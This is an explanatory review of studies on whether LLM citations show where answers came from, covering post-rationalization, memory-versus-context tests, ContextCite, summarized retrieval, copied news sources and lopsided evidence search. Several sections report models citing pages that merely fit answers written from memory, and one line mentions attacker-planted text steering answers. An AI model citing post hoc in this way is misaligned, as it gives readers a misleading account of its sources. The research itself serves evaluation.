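Unsupported citations do less harm if readers notice them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this in March 2024 with 303 people recruited online. Each person asked ten of their own questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations from a Google search for the answer, and others saw random ones taken from other people's questions.

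People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations were no more convincing than one. They trusted answers less when the citations were random than when they came from a search. The researchers added the search results after GPT-4 had written each answer and didn't check whether the sources supported it, so the extra trust was a response to links that looked suitable.

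Participants checked a citation for about 10% of the answers that had one (193 of 1,976). Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address. Participants must have read the cited page for even fewer answers, unless they looked up pages by other means.

People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. This doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, because people may have been more likely to check answers they already doubted. Checked answers with random citations had an average rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Most people who looked at a citation's address probably noticed when it was unrelated to their question.

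Checking a citation's web address is much less useful for catching the failures that Onweller and colleagues found. Most citations in their study led to working pages on the right topic, so the addresses would have looked fine. A reader has to open the page and look for the claimed fact to notice that it is missing.

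## Does a supporting citation show that a claim is true, or where it came from?

A source can support a claim even if the claim is false or the model did not get it from that source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model writes a sentence from memory and then cites a page that fits it.

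Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The causal effect is the hardest to check, because almost any model can write "The capital of Germany is Berlin" without the page it cites.

### Pasting a phrase into the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for answering from documents. The model answered real user questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", for which the model had cited one document, pasted it at the end of another document, and asked the question again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was chosen at random, 57% if the model had marked it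 as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which the documents lacked the pasted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. The citation switched in this way for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

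For documents that the answer already cited elsewhere, Qwen cited the altered version in 79% to 90% of cases. In the control, it cited the same documents in every case without the pasted words, so the high rate can't be attributed to those words. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, so their 55% could be inflated in the same way if it includes citations for other statements.

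Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse.

Both experiments show that a model can cite a passage because its words match the answer, but not that the answer came from memory. The Ledger article was still among the passages, so the model may have taken the name from it and then cited the wrong page. Khan and Bhuyan also note that a model told to answer from the passages may simply be following instructions when it cites the altered passage, since that passage does contain the words.

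*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) also suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes inside a model. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then swapped internal signals between the two runs to find which ones affected the model's tendency to start a citation. The match between "Uganda" in the question and "Uganda" in the document strongly affected that tendency, but the signal at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most influential. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. The study tested one small model on single-fact questions, and longer reports may work differently.

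### Changing the fact in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They looked for a number, often a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that still gives the original number is relying on memory. In one case, the altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

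Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from the model's memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as claims taken from the passages.

The rate depends on how far the researchers moved the date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory |
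|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the first row is the best estimate of how often these models ignore a plausible source. Even small clues to the right answer can distort the test. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages' text but not their titles. A title like "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave away the right year, and the measured rates were up to several times as high.

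They also ran entailment models on the claims and found that these couldn't identify which claims came from memory. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model starts from an answer and cites a page that agrees with it. That explanation works for ordinary use, where the cited page is unaltered and the claim rightly passes a support check. But it doesn't explain this experiment, in which the passages contradicted every claim from memory. A good checker should have rejected "1037" when the cited passage gave 1866, so the result is better evidence that these entailment models miss wrong dates.

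### Removing parts of the input

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate reliance without changing any facts. Like SelfCite's training reward, their method removes text from the input and measures how much less likely the model's statement becomes. It does this many times, keeping or dropping each sentence at random, and then fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

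where *p* is the probability of the statement, *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* was kept and 0 if it was dropped, and the weight *wᵢ* estimates how much the model relied on that sentence. The left side is used because a probability can't go above 1, but its log-odds can take any value.

Suppose a model writes that the Lower Marling footbridge opened in 1931. Its input has two sentences. Sentence A is "Our footbridge, opened in 1931, needs new planks", and sentence B is "Several bridges in the valley date from the early 1930s."

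| Sentences kept | Probability of "1931" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| A only | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| B only | 0.18 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.2 |

Adding A raises the log-odds by 4.4 whether or not B is there, and adding B raises them by 0.7, so the method gives A a weight of about 4.4 and B about 0.7. Real inputs are much longer, but usually only a few sentences affect a given statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a fitting method that pushes most weights to zero, so in one of their examples 32 random removals were enough for a 98-sentence input.

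Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect weights near zero to indicate that a statement was written from memory. But as with SelfCite's reward, the weights may also be low when the model read the date in the newsletter but could have recalled it. When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, its scores ranked a claim from memory above a claim from the passages only 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. The test had only 35 claims from memory, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%, but even 61% would be of little practical use.

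The formula also adds up the effects of individual sentences, which suits facts that a single sentence supplies. It fits less well when two sentences matter only together, for example when a musician's age at an album's release has to be calculated from a birth date in one sentence and a release date in the other. The method needs 32 to 256 extra runs of the model over the input, as well as the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide.

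### When does the origin matter?

A reader who only wants to know when the footbridge opened may not care how the model arrived at 1931. For that reader, support is the right thing to measure. If the newsletter gives that date and is right, the reader can verify the claim, and a page found afterwards is as useful as one the model read first.

Where a claim came from matters to people who need to fix or predict what a system does. If a model misreads a passage, no source supports the resulting claim, and a support check shows only that something is wrong. ContextCite can identify the misread passage. It can also find text that an attacker has planted in a web page to control the answer. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

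The difference also matters when a source is updated. If the parish corrects its newsletter, a system that relies on the newsletter will correct its answer, while one that writes from memory may repeat the old date and cite the corrected page. A model that starts with an answer and looks for a page that supports it can also easily overlook one that contradicts it, and a reader who sees only the supporting page has no way to notice the omission.

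### When the model reads a summary

A claim can also lose its link to its source before the writing starts. Deep research systems often divide work among agents that pass notes to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that paraphrased a note citing a 1992 Berkshire shareholder letter and dropped the citation. In another case, a report cited a survey of central banks for information that the note had credited to a different World Bank document.

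Many systems shorten the retrieved text to save computing time, so the writing model cites a summary. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave such citations an "emitted" score, which compares a sentence with the shortened text the model received, and a "grounded" score, which compares it with the original passages. If the shortened text doesn't record where it came from, a program picks the ten original sentences that share the most words with it and keeps those that an entailment model classifies as supporting it by themselves.

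The table gives results for 944 factual questions. The last two columns show the share of claims that the same entailment model found unsupported.

| What the writing model saw | Citation precision, emitted | Citation precision, grounded | Unsupported by what it saw | Unsupported by the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 0.51 | 0.51 | 44% | 44% |
| Selected whole sentences | 0.49 | 0.49 | 46% | 46% |
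| A written summary | 0.86 | 0.12 | 17% | 88% |
| Passages with words deleted | 0.53 | 0.10 | 51% | 90% |

Using summaries raises the emitted score for citation precision from 0.51 to 0.86, but this doesn't by itself show that the citations are better, because a claim can easily match a short summary. For example, the model wrote that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited a summary that contains exactly that claim but has no link to any original page.

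The grounded scores are probably too low. The shortened texts in the last row contain only words from their original passages, yet the program found an original sentence to support just 40% of them. Some had presumably lost their meaning, but others may have combined two sentences, which the program can't handle. Mody cautions that a failed search doesn't mean the support is missing, and that no person checked the scores. A second entailment model gave a similar gap for summaries on 100 of the questions (0.78 against 0.13), so the gap doesn't depend on a single scoring model, though its true size is uncertain.

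Selecting whole sentences avoids the problem because each one can still be traced to its place in the source. However, the share of expected answers found fell from 34% with the full passages to 26% with the selected sentences.

### Supported and still false

When a source is wrong, a faithful system repeats the error. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the models gave the planted false number in 84% to 99% of the cases with a clear result. Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967, and cited the altered passages. That citation is supported and faithful. Qwen2.5-14B included an objection to the source in about a quarter of all its answers, such as a remark that a date seemed too late, but these warnings don't improve a score that measures only support.

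Old pages cause the same problem even when nobody has made a mistake. A council page from 1975 that says "The footbridge is open daily" supports the sentence "The footbridge is open", though the bridge closed in 1978. Rating the council's reliability wouldn't help, because the page was accurate when the council wrote it. None of these studies measured how often AI systems cite outdated pages.

### Several pages, one source

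Several sources making the same claim justify more trust than one only if they reached it independently. Suppose a newspaper is four times as likely to print a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a reader starts by giving the claim a 20% chance of being true. One article raises this to 50%. Three independent articles raise it to 94%, while one article and two reprints of it leave it at 50%. Citation precision counts each reprint as a fully correct citation, the same as an independent article.

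Reprints are common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 were nearly identical to an article from another outlet. They labeled 150 of the matching pairs with an AI assistant's help and judged that 82% were copies or shared a source. Most of the rest matched because of repeated text such as login notices. The 18.9% figure is still likely to be an underestimate, because the sample left out the matching copies of many articles and the matching program missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

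Metales and colleagues also asked four models whether claims about invented people were true. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim.

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are reprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

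The two small models treated copied reports as confirmation even when given a note about the copying. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note well, but real web pages don't come with one. All four models are now old. Because the people in the reports were invented, the models also had no other information about them.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for judging a claim's sources. The judge traces each cited page to its "evidence root", the original source of its information, and requires at least two different roots. Two reporters who attended the same event count as separate roots, but a newspaper's rewrite of another newspaper's story doesn't add one. The rule is sensible, though it's often unclear from a page where its information came from.

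Wikipedia makes it harder to trace where a claim came from. A website may copy an unsourced sentence from Wikipedia, and an editor may later cite that website as the sentence's source. In a source-linked corpus, the citation would appear to support the sentence. An AI report that cites both pages would seem to have two sources, even though the claim came only from Wikipedia. How often this happens is unknown, but there are many opportunities for it. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), an audit of AI search engines, found that they cited Wikipedia more than any other site.

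That audit was mainly about pages written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and ran an AI-text detector on the 19,154 cited pages they could download. About 16% appeared to be AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The detector seldom mistakes human writing for AI writing, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion in the audit, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 23%. But more than a quarter of the cited pages couldn't be read, and reputable news sites block automated visitors more often than other sites do, so the share among all cited pages may be lower. The audit didn't check whether the AI-written pages were accurate, and some may be. An AI-written page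 may also just reword other pages that the engine already cites, which would make it another copy of them.

### The evidence a report leaves out

Sources often disagree, and a report can then be fully supported whichever side it takes. If the newsletter dates the footbridge to 1931 and the council minutes date it to 1932, a sentence giving either year counts as supported if it cites the matching source. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should record contradictions between sources. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that between 55% and 95% of deep research agents' answers to debate questions were one-sided, depending on the agent. Not all of these answers are errors, because the evidence on some questions is also one-sided.

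In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how searching can skew the evidence a model finds. They used 200 medical questions from systematic reviews, with about 16 studies per question. Each study has a score from −1 to 1 for which side it supports and how strongly. A model searched for four rounds and opened one study per round, so it read at most a quarter of the studies for a typical question.

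Xiao and colleagues ran each search twice, once with the supporting studies listed first and once with the opposing studies first. The available evidence was the same, but the average score of the studies the model read changed by 0.24 between the two orders. A report based on either set could cite every study correctly. The researchers scored the studies the model opened, not finished reports, so a careful writer might still have noticed that the sample was lopsided.

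They also propose a correction that predicts the scores of the unread studies and gives more weight to studies the search was unlikely to open. This reduced the effect of the order from 0.24 to 0.15, but it improved the estimate of the full set's average by only 9%. The correction also requires the system's probability of choosing each document, which isn't published for commercial agents.

A corpus of articles and their sources can't reveal such selection. MegaWika 2 records the pages that Wikipedia's editors cited, but not the ones they read and rejected or never found. Wikipedia's edit history preserves some citations that editors later removed, but MegaWika 2 has only one version of each article, and neither includes pages that nobody ever cited. If an article cites three pages for 1931, its record looks the same whether or not the editor knew of the council minutes.

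To test for omission, an evaluator needs a set of documents fixed in advance, including those the report doesn't cite, and a judgment of what each one says about the question. Systematic reviews are useful because their authors have already searched for the relevant studies. The evaluator also needs a log of which documents the system's searches returned and which ones the system opened, to tell whether it failed to find an opposing study or read it and left it out. The evaluator should group copies of the same document so that ten reprints don't count for more than one independent report.

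Inaccessible documents limit what even this data can show. Suppose a quarter of the studies are behind paywalls and the rest average 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average for the whole set could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55 (0.75 × 0.4 ± 0.25). The evidence may be nearly balanced or clearly favor one side, and a report that cites only the open studies would look equally well supported in both cases.
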